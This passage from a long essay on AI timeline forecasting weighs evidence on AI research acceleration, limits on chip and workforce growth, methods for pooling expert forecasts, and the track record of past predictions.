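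The project's earlier model put a slightly harder coding milestone in December 2028, and Lifland had similarly adjusted that date to 2030. In August, Lifland still thought 2030 was the better estimate, but the November evidence then suggested that the model's forecast of progress had been too slow.

### Measurements from inside the companies

In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

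In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could finish at March's 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

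Odds are a better measure of this trend than percentages, because a percentage can't keep doubling. The odds of success on the shorter tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.85, doubling every 4.6 months, and the odds on the longer tasks doubled every 3.8 months. If the odds on the shorter tasks keep rising at that rate, agents will reach 90% success on them about 16 months after October and 99% after 32 months. The data don't show which success rate a company would need before it replaced its human engineers.

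Success also varied by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An automated coder has to be good enough at all the coding that matters, so its arrival date depends more on the weak areas than on the average. OpenAI itself expects overall research to speed up less than these measures suggest, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

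Two weeks earlier, METR had published a report on Anthropic, after its staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing employees. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, this fits the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI.

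That figure is sensitive to the choice of method and data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. With 1.4, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of only 1.3. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

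Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from better methods and larger training runs. Faster research speeds up only the methods, so they must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour, and a two- to threefold speedup requires four to nine times the labour. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a figure of about twelvefold.

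Tadepalli finds this implausible. If AI made every researcher even seven times faster, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers before giving up its best models. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to have the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3x. Because the comparison is with GPT-5.2, an older model, the estimate leaves out any speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided.

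Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic has been giving its researchers more computing power for experiments, an explanation METR did not rule out, although it did rule out larger training runs. If that computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would have raised overall progress by a factor of 1.24. Google DeepMind's models had been well behind but recently returned to the frontier, which also counts against the idea that whoever has the best internal AI will extend its lead.

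The dispute makes a large difference to the dates. With Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time and 20x finish, a present uplift of 12x puts the automated coder four months away, and 1.3x puts it 30 months away. (The comparison is loose, because both figures describe research as a whole.)

For their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, with results from February 2027 to mid-2028. The latest date comes from extrapolating the staff's own reports of their uplift. The earliest comes from the AI Futures Model, after the forecasters kept only the simulated histories in which AI's contribution to the pace of progress matched METR's estimate. The model had assigned a very low probability to so large a speed-up, so few histories remain, and they come from a part of the model that the forecasters had little reason to trust.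 When they also required the histories to show a 1.2x speed-up in May, the dates moved later. Most of the methods rely on METR's report or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is again weaker evidence than it looks.

Acceleration is awkward evidence for a concentrated forecast. If progress at Anthropic doubled its pace within about a year, the forecast date should move earlier, but the pace can no longer be considered stable. It could double again, or fall back if the cause was a one-off increase in computing for experiments. Mowshowitz agrees that the date should move earlier but warns that small changes in how fast an exponential process accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

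### From coding to transformative AI

The dates so far are for automating coding or AI research. A forecast for transformative AI must also estimate how much longer that would take. The usual argument for a short gap is the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, so each later milestone takes fewer months than it would have at the old pace.

The feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research also narrows the uncertainty about how long it takes to get from the automated coder to transformative AI. If that step would take two to twenty years of research at the old pace, and AI makes research ten times as fast, it would take between ten weeks and two years. A forecaster could then give a narrow range of dates while knowing very little about how much work remains. If AI only doubles the pace, the step would take one to ten years.

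A concentrated forecast for transformative AI requires confidence that the loop will be strong. Cotra's argument about easy discoveries applies here too, since each improvement is harder to find than the last. The human workforce is growing no faster than before, so AI's contribution must keep rising just to maintain the new pace of progress. The acceleration fades if AI's contribution rises more slowly than that, but compounds if it rises faster, in which case Cotra finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Some steps also take time however quick the researchers are. For example, a new AI must be trained before a better method can have any effect. In August the AI Futures Project added this step to its model, and the model's estimated chance of a very fast transition fell.

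Halstead takes the loop seriously but is still uncertain how long it will take to get from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. To allow for AI improving chip design, Halstead capped this time at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. To allow for unforeseen delays, Halstead also set a six-month minimum with 25% probability.

A forecaster could be certain about coding and still have a broad forecast for transformative AI. Suppose a forecaster knows exactly when the automated coder will arrive, and their forecast for the remaining gap is lognormal with a median of two years and a log-spread of 1.3. Their 80% interval for transformative AI then runs from about five months after the automated coder to more than ten years after it. Evidence about the strength of the loop would narrow that interval, as would evidence on whether skill at AI research carries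 over quickly to fields where data is scarce, but better measurements of coding would not.

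## Will the yearly chance of arrival peak around 2030 and then fall?

The trends behind a concentrated forecast come from a period when computing power and research staff grew unusually fast. If that growth slows around 2030, progress should slow too, and if AGI hasn't arrived by then, the chance of it arriving in any given year would fall. Benjamin Todd makes this argument in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (80,000 Hours, March 2025, updated October 2026). Todd objects to the common view that, since nobody knows when AGI will come, it is about as likely to arrive in the next five years as in the five after that.

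### Why growth matters

AI companies improve their models by using more computing power, or "compute", and by finding better algorithms. Suppose a milestone needs some unknown multiple of today's compute, perhaps ten times as much or perhaps 10,000 times. A forecaster who doesn't know the multiple could give each tenfold increase in compute the same probability of being the one that reaches the milestone. The faster compute grows in a given year, the more of this range the industry covers, and the higher the chance of reaching the milestone that year.

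In an invented example, the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere on a logarithmic scale between today's compute and 100,000 times as much, a range of five factors of ten. Threefold growth covers log₁₀(3), or 0.48, of a factor of ten each year, which is 9.5% of the range. Growth of 50% a year covers only 3.5%. If growth drops from threefold to 50% at the end of 2029, the yearly chance of arrival rises from 9.5% in 2027 to 12% in 2029, because the lower requirements have been ruled out. It then falls to 5% in 2030. At the start of 2030 there is still a 71% chance that the milestone lies ahead, spread over the next twenty years.

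The argument would fail if every experiment had the same small chance of producing a breakthrough. An industry that had stopped growing would still run a record number of experiments each year, so the yearly chance would level off at its highest value. Todd replies that each discovery makes the next one harder, so a steady rate of progress needs an exponentially growing workforce. That seems right for the steady improvement of existing methods, but it is less clear for rare conceptual advances such as deep learning, which Todd thinks come about every ten years. If AGI needs another such advance, researchers might be nearly as likely to find it in 2035 as in 2029.

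### The limits

The compute available for training and running AI is growing about threefold a year, according to 80,000 Hours. Spending on AI chips doubles each year, and the chips become about 1.6 times as efficient at AI work. Training compute has grown faster, about fourfold a year, because companies have devoted a rising share of their chips to it.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the world's leading AI chips. These already take up around half of its most advanced production, which until recently went mostly to mobile phones, so their share can double only once more. Further growth would then have to wait for new factories. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers, has had a similar one-off boost. It used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it, so from here it can grow only as fast as total training compute.

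New chip factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the advanced ones. Todd thinks that even at full stretch ASML might supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow by 20% a year from 2029. (The estimate draws on remarks by the chip analyst Dylan Patel.) If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, compute grows by a factor of

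1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56,

or roughly 50% a year. A tenfold increase, which takes about two years at the present rate, would then take more than five. The 30% may itself be optimistic, because efficiency gains also depend on a growing research workforce, and chip sales pay for much of that research.

Electricity could become scarce too. At current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase by 2030 would take that to 40% or more. The country could build the power plants, but construction takes time, and regulators or a shortage of skilled workers could delay it.

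Researchers are harder to count. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, but many of them work in sales or other jobs that don't advance the technology. If the relevant workforce has to double every one to three years, companies will eventually run out of talented people to hire. Todd expects workforce growth to slow in the early 2030s. Slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute for their experiments. Todd estimates that two years' worth of progress would take three to five years if only compute growth slowed, and five to seven if workforce growth also slowed dramatically.

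A related argument, based on funding, puts the turning point after about 2028. Models trained on the two-gigawatt systems expected in 2028–2030 might use about 900 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. The next step up would require a training system costing around a trillion dollars, which no company is likely to build unless AI revenue has by then reached something like a trillion dollars a year. Even with that revenue, chip production might not catch up until the mid-2030s. Without that revenue, compute would grow only about as fast as chips get cheaper. At 1.4-fold a year, another 900-fold increase would take twenty years.

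Someone could accept that limits on inputs will slow progress after 2030 and still expect AGI before 2040, because ten years of slower progress may be enough to reach it. These limits make the distribution's tail longer, but its length also depends on how much work remains in 2030.

The AI Futures Project also expects a slowdown. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the pace of *AI 2027*, the scenario would reach fully automated coding in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in training compute and human labour, which would delay both milestones further unless AI's own contribution to research compensated.

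### How sharp is the peak?

Assuming no major pause, Todd very roughly puts 40% on a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years, 30% on a medium one, in which this happens later but before 2036, and 30% on everything else. The table shows the yearly chance of arrival that would produce each figure if the fast scenario means arrival by the end of 2029.

| Period | Probability | Chance of arrival in the period if not before | Yearly chance |
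|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| 2030–2035 | 30% | 50% | 11% |
| After 2035, or never | 30% | – | 3%, if half of this arrives by the end of 2055 |

The median falls in mid-2031. The yearly chance is highest before 2030, consistent with the argument, but then drops by only about a third. The steeper fall comes after 2035, and its size depends on how the last 30% is divided between the late 2030s, later decades and never, which Todd doesn't specify.

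Todd also warns that his probabilities can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. If 25 points move from the fast scenario to the last row, the yearly chance is 5% before 2030 and 7% from 2030 to 2035, so the peak comes in the 2030s. Limits on inputs are a good reason to expect the yearly chance to fall eventually, but Todd's probabilities are too rough to date the start of the decline.

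Even so, the shape differs from both a concentrated forecast and a flat yearly chance. With the yearly chances in the table, there is a 21% probability that transformative AI will not have arrived by the end of 2045. If the chance stayed at 16% a year, that probability would be 4%. Under the concentrated forecast in the running example, it is well below 1%.

Brendan Halstead's forecast for the automated coder in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* has a more pronounced early peak. The probabilities imply a yearly chance of about 25% until January 2029, 20% during 2029, 13% from 2030 to 2034 and 4.5% from 2035 to 2049. However, Halstead stretched this tail partly because the model seemed overconfident, a reason unrelated to chips or electricity.

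Doubt of that kind can produce a falling yearly chance even when nothing slows down. A forecaster might be undecided between an easy world, where the chance of arrival is 30% every year, and a hard one, where it is 3%. If the two are equally likely, the chance for the coming year is 16.5%. After six years without arrival, the forecaster should think the hard world is about seven times as likely as the easy one, and the chance for the next year falls to about 6%. Uncertainty about how hard AGI is therefore puts some early peak in the forecast, and limits on inputs add to it.

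### Could money or AI remove the limits?

Companies might overcome the bottlenecks by spending more. Revenue from frontier AI is running at about $100 billion a year. It has more than tripled every year since 2022, and it grew at an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. It would reach $1 trillion in about two years at threefold growth and in 16 months at 5.5-fold. TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the last five years, so customers with that much revenue could finance a far larger expansion. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford two or three times the present price.

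This reply works better for electricity than for chips. Todd's 20% growth rate is already based on the assumption that ASML is making machines as fast as it can, and a surge of orders in 2029 wouldn't create a second company like ASML by 2030.

Revenue also depends on AI progress, which is what is being forecast. Todd describes a future in which AI becomes superhuman at well-defined tasks but stays poor at long, messy ones. In that future, revenue would stop growing once AI had automated the tasks it could do, open-source models would catch up and reduce profits, and investment would become harder to justify. Trillions in revenue are therefore most likely in futures where AI is already close to transforming the economy. That revenue would raise the chance of arrival in the early 2030s, but it may not exist in the futures that make up the long tail.

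AI could also replace scarce human researchers, creating a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Todd thinks companies are racing to reach this point before they run short of people, and expects the race to be decided between 2028 and 2032.

METR's November report on Anthropic is the best evidence that AI might win that race. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. The finding deserves some caution because METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

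Some economists have argued that extra research labour achieves little without extra compute for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws the narrower conclusion that only the strong forms of this view are ruled out, because added AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress. Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, and always considered that the most plausible version of the view. Some better algorithms may also emerge only in larger training runs than anyone has yet tried, and extra labour could not find those without more compute.

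AIs that do research could make up for a shortage of people more easily than for a shortage of chips, which they need both to run and to do experiments. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before any of Todd's limits would have much effect. If they are right, the limits on chips will affect how far an intelligence explosion goes but will come too late to prevent it from starting. For a forecaster who agrees with them, the input argument mostly applies to futures in which the superhuman AI researcher doesn't arrive on time.

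### The sudden drop in pretraining loss

Todd's case would be weaker if progress were already speeding up for reasons that don't depend on growing inputs. OpenAI's newest data might be a sign of this. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and a model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these data, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

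Under the usual scaling laws, loss falls by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. If compute for pretraining had been growing threefold a year, making loss fall seven times as fast with unchanged methods would require compute to grow 3⁷-fold a year, or more than 2,000-fold. Nobody can build chips that fast, so either OpenAI found much better methods or it began to use compute and ideas that it already had.

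The LessWrong user gw argues for the latter in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, the company fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and then scaled up quickly with chips it already owned. gw calls this the null hypothesis, without claiming that it is certainly true, and thinks METR should have discussed it.

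The older data fit this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The earlier pace of 0.022 a year is therefore an unusually slow baseline. If the recent pace lasted from February to November, loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year over the whole period, roughly twice the earlier pace and a third of the recent one. If the jump was a one-off, that average is probably a better guide to the next few years.

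Pretraining loss also misses a lot of progress. OpenAI's models improved enormously between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost entirely through reinforcement learning and other training that comes after pretraining. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on that later stage, as Kaplan stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader measures of ability don't show the same break in trend. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

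The two explanations have opposite implications for the peak. A company can use up a backlog of ideas and idle chips only once, so a catch-up would make the peak earlier and sharper by bringing dates forward and leaving less to draw on in the 2030s. If AI is instead making pretraining more efficient and can keep doing so, progress may no longer need threefold growth in chips. OpenAI's next few models should help show which explanation is right, because a backlog can't sustain a fall of 0.156 a year for long.

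### What should a quiet stretch do to a forecast?

If years pass without the milestone arriving and there is no other news, the new median is the date by which the survival probability will have fallen to half its present value. In the running example, survival is 50% after six years, so the new median is the date at which the original forecast put survival at 25%.

The table shows the remaining wait, in years, after periods of different lengths without arrival. The last column uses the early-peak example from before, in which the yearly chance is 12.5% for five years and 2% afterwards.

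| Quiet years so far | Concentrated | Broad | Early peak, long tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 8.4 | 34 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 10.4 | 34 |

The concentrated forecaster keeps expecting arrival soon, even after being wrong for years. Under the early-peak forecast, each year without arrival before the drop adds more than five years to the median wait. Outsiders might mistake this jump for panic or a change of mind, but the forecaster would only be following the original forecast. The exact number of years means little, because the tail is so flat that a small change in the chance of arrival before the drop moves the median by many years.

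Years without arrival are also evidence about which forecaster to trust. Someone who starts with equal credence in the concentrated and broad forecasters should lean slightly towards the concentrated one after two such years, at odds of about 5 to 4, because the broad one had given a 20% chance of arrival by then. After six years the odds are even again, and after ten they favour the broad forecaster by more than three to one.

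A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would reduce its uncertainty about when the automated coder will arrive. One of the forecasters replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily go up. They would probably become slightly more confident if the milestone came to look nearer or no further away, but they might become less confident if it came to look more distant, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years in the late tail, when compute and research labour grow more slowly.

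The running example behaves the same way. After six years without arrival, the concentrated forecaster's 80% interval narrows from 6.4 years to 5.3, while the broad forecaster's widens from 31 years to 44.

In practice, a forecaster still waiting at the end of 2029 will also know whether AI can do longer and messier work than before, and whether compute is still tripling every year. In the invented example with five factors of ten, the median would then be 3.7 years away if compute were still tripling, and ten years away if its growth had slowed to 50% a year.

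## What evidence supports a broad forecast?

Limits on chips and researchers justify a longer late tail in a forecast, but not a wider early end. Toby Ord argues for a forecast that is broad at both ends, starting from the fact that well-informed people disagree.

### Disagreement among peers

Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* if they are equally well placed to judge a question. In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that a forecaster who disagrees with a peer should expect the peer's judgment to be better about half the time. Anyone with a narrow range of dates has to treat disagreeing peers as very unlikely to be right. The peers also come from several fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all the evidence and rules of thumb they bring.

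Many of these experts have wide distributions of their own. Ord points to the research group Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

How much disagreement between experts widens a combined forecast depends on how much uncertainty each expert already states. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which reports on the LEAP surveys, attributes about half the total variation in answers to disagreement between experts and about half to uncertainty within each expert's forecast. Replacing one typical panellist's forecast with an equal-weight average of the whole panel's therefore doubles the variance and widens the standard deviation by about 41%. The same step would widen the standard deviation by less than 5% for the three AI Futures forecasters, who disagree much less.

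Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of Ord's essay but replied that deferring to other experts changes his forecast very little. It makes his distribution a bit wider and his median a bit later, and raises the probability he gives to very early arrival. He usually publishes figures close to what he would believe without deferring, to avoid a cascade in which forecasters copy one another and their agreement stops being evidence. For example, Ajeya Cotra has said that she defers heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and to engineers with similar hands-on experience, so counting the two as separate peers counts some of the same evidence twice.

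Greenblatt could be right about his own case. Someone who knows the opposing arguments well and has found a particular mistake in them has a reason to give the other side less than half the weight. But forecasters on the other side often believe they have found a mistake in his arguments, and an outsider usually can't tell which of them has found a real one.

### Two ways to average

Ord suggests mixing several experts' forecasts by averaging their probabilities. There are other ways to pool forecasts, and the choice of method can matter more than the choice of experts.

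Suppose two hypothetical experts have lognormal forecasts with a log-spread of 0.6, but the early expert's median is 2 years and the late expert's is 14. Their forecasts can be pooled by averaging the probabilities they give to each period. A second method is to average the logarithms of their densities at each date, convert the averages back to densities, and rescale them so that the total probability is 100%. Because the two forecasts have the same log-spread, the second method produces another lognormal with that log-spread and a median of √(2 × 14), or about 5.3 years.

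| | Before year 3 | Years 3 to 10 | After year 10 | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early expert | 75% | 25% | 0.4% | 0.9 to 4.3 years |
| Late expert | 0.5% | 28% | 71% | 6.5 to 30 years |
| Average of probabilities | 38% | 26% | 36% | 1.2 to 23 years |
| Average of logarithms | 17% | 68% | 14% | 2.5 to 11 years |

Both averages have a median of 5.3 years, but averaging the logarithms puts 68% of the probability between years 3 and 10, where neither expert puts more than 28%. The resulting forecast is no broader on a logarithmic scale than either expert's own, even though their medians differ by a factor of seven.

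Averaging the probabilities makes sense if one expert has understood the situation and the other has not. Averaging the logarithms makes more sense if each has part of the evidence and the truth probably lies between them. Much of the disagreement about AI looks like the first case, since it is about whether AI research will speed itself up dramatically, and the two sides have no particular reason to meet at a date in the middle. But between 2023 and Ord's essay of March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's dates moved later and Ege Erdil's moved earlier, which is some evidence for the second case, since one would expect it if each had been missing something the other knew.

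The logarithmic method also lets a single expert rule out a date for the whole pool by assigning it zero density. Averaging the probabilities is safer for a planner who wants to be ready for every outcome that a serious expert considers likely.

Even a little deference can create a long tail. A forecaster who gives the early expert four times the weight of the late one when averaging their probabilities gets a 15% chance of arrival after year 10, compared with 0.4% from the early expert alone. Greenblatt's small adjustment is reasonable for someone whose own distribution is already fairly wide, but a forecaster with a narrow distribution who makes the adjustment will no longer have a narrow one.

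### How many benchmarks are left?

Even if experts agreed on how fast AI is improving, they might not know how far it has to go. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80000_Hours, 2026), a summary of an interview Ord recorded in July, gives this as one of several reasons AGI could be more than a decade away. AI repeatedly goes from poor to nearly perfect scores on a benchmark, and researchers then find another ability it lacks, so there may be one more layer of ability to master or ten.

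AI can master a layer quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best AI score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 94% by September 2026. Suppose each remaining layer takes two years, AI has to master them one after another, and the number left is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. The 80% interval for mastering them all then runs from 2 to 18 years, even though the forecaster knows the pace exactly.

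The interval shrinks if AI speeds up its own research. If each layer takes 20% less time than the one before, the interval runs from 2 years to less than 9. It would shrink further if AI mastered several layers at once.

Ord also thinks recent progress is a poor guide to future progress on tasks whose results are hard to check. Reasoning models improved so much at mathematics and coding because a computer could try a problem many times, check each answer and reinforce whatever had worked. To learn to run a profitable café this way, an AI would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Ord says there is little theory about how an AI would reach superhuman level at such skills.

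Some of the missing skills may also require ideas that nobody has had yet. Ord's past examples of such ideas include connectionism, the approach of building intelligence from networks of simple units. In mathematics, Ord is less impressed by a hard proof than by a new field such as Claude Shannon's information theory, which let people ask questions they could not have stated before. In July, Ord saw no sign that AI could create such a field.

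Benjamin Todd reports that OpenAI later published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026, and that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. The gap turned out to be small, at least for proofs, which weakens the argument that original work must wait for a conceptual breakthrough. But proofs are among the easiest things to check, so these results fit Ord's point about checkable answers very well and give little information about the café.

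AI also hasn't needed a new paradigm so far. In February 2026, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* identified only two breaks in AI's long-run trends. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and the length of tasks AI could do began to grow faster around 2024, when models started using more computing power for each answer. Alexander doesn't count the second as a new paradigm. If the existing approach keeps working, the chance that AI needs another great idea should fall. Ord thinks that if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or middle 2030s, this may be a sign that more than gradual improvement is needed. This supports a long tail after 2035 and is compatible with a high chance of arrival before then.

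An intelligent AI may also still lack experience. Ord compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who still has to apply for entry-level jobs. Acquiring the relationships, trust and practical knowledge for a senior role might take six months to 20 years, depending on the job. This delay matters a great deal for a forecast of mass unemployment, but less for a forecast of a doubling in the rate of technological progress, another sign in Ord's definition of transformative AI, because an AI might achieve that doubling without running a large company.

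### Forecasting from ignorance

A forecaster could also ignore how today's AI works and ask only how long people have been trying to build AGI. Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. He imagined someone who starts by considering every possible daily chance of sunrise equally likely, and who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past *N* days. This person should give a probability of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) that the sun will rise tomorrow.

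Applied to AI, each year since the field's founding conference at Dartmouth in 1956 is a trial, and each has ended in failure. After 70 failures, the chance of another failure next year is 71/72. Multiplying the chances for successive years gives the survival probability after *k* more years:

71/(71 + *k*).

This forecast gives a 10% chance of AGI within 8 years, a 50% chance within 71 years and a 90% chance within 639 years. It is about as broad as a forecast can be, and its mean wait is infinite.

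Someone who applied the rule in 1956 would have given researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year, which is implausibly high. If the trials are months instead of years, the 50% applies to the first month, which is even less plausible, but today's forecast hardly changes.

Tom Davidson repaired the rule in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson replaced the 50% with a *first-trial probability* chosen by looking at other ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to build, and at technologies that transformed work and society. A value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 seemed reasonable, with 1 in 300 as the central choice. If the first-trial probability is 1/*X* and the other settings match Laplace's, the survival probability after 70 failures becomes

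(69 + *X*)/(69 + *X* + *k*).

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI within 8 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 10% | 71 years |
| 1 in 100 | 4.5% | 169 years |
| 1 in 300 | 2.1% | 369 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 1,069 years |

Davidson also varied the starting date, the speed at which failures lower the forecast, and the definition of a trial. With calendar years as trials, Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4%. Using increases in the total number of years that researchers have worked on AI as trials raised it to 8%, and using increases in computing power raised it to 15%, because both were growing so quickly that a few years contained many trials. A weighted combination gave 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other weights and settings that Davidson found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

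Davidson meant these figures as a starting point for someone who had been isolated since 1956 and knew only what had gone into AI research and that AGI had not been built. A forecaster in 2026 knows far more and shouldn't give these figures much weight, but even a little weight has a large effect on the late tail. If the concentrated forecaster from the running example gave Laplace's rule 20% weight, the chance of arrival after twenty years would rise from 0.1% to 16%, while the chance of arrival within two years would rise only from 0.3% to 0.8%. Ignorance about AI is therefore a reason to keep a long tail, but it doesn't explain why Ord and Kokotajlo worry about next year.

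### What went wrong with biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s, used much more information. It estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and how soon AI companies could afford it. The first estimate was a weighted average of several "anchors" based on comparisons with biology. One anchor was based on the assumption that AGI would need about as much computing capacity as a human brain, and another on the total computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution.

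For the second quantity, Cotra projected *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. The resulting forecast centred on the 2050s.

Alexander's review found that the anchors, the strange part of the method, had held up well. Cotra had also roughly predicted the boom in data centres. The serious error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they improved by about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year, instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

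Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of six image-recognition models, which measured how much less computation each needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012. She then adjusted the estimate towards slower progress, and said that algorithmic progress was the part of the forecast she had studied least. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and matching AlexNet was easy by 2020.

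The model required growth of about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. An anchor ten times too high would have added only a year or two. Running Davidson's 2023 revision of the model with the corrected growth figures moves its median from 2043 to 2030.

The distribution had a long tail, but it was too thin at the early end. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of February 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had complained that the model treated its most important growth rates as fixed numbers. If Cotra had allowed for growth of between twofold and elevenfold a year, a trillionfold increase would have taken between 11.5 and 40 years, and early dates would have looked much less surprising.

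A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected a less innocent explanation, that social pressure had fixed the conclusion in advance. If Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, the commenter thought, some other input would have changed to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that Cotra had very little freedom, because she had used the only suitable study. The commenter answered that when Cotra later moved her forecast earlier, she gave about five reasons, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress, so a reasonable version of the model could have given earlier dates all along. Outsiders can't settle this, but if forecasters do shift their dates towards what sounds respectable, their published forecasts will agree more than their evidence justifies, and a range built from those forecasts will be too narrow.

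### The forecasters' record

In October 2026 Todd scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd calculates that reading the leaders' "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

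| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI can do with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
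| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

The last forecast was 28 years out. The LEAP experts were closer. In 2025, they gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

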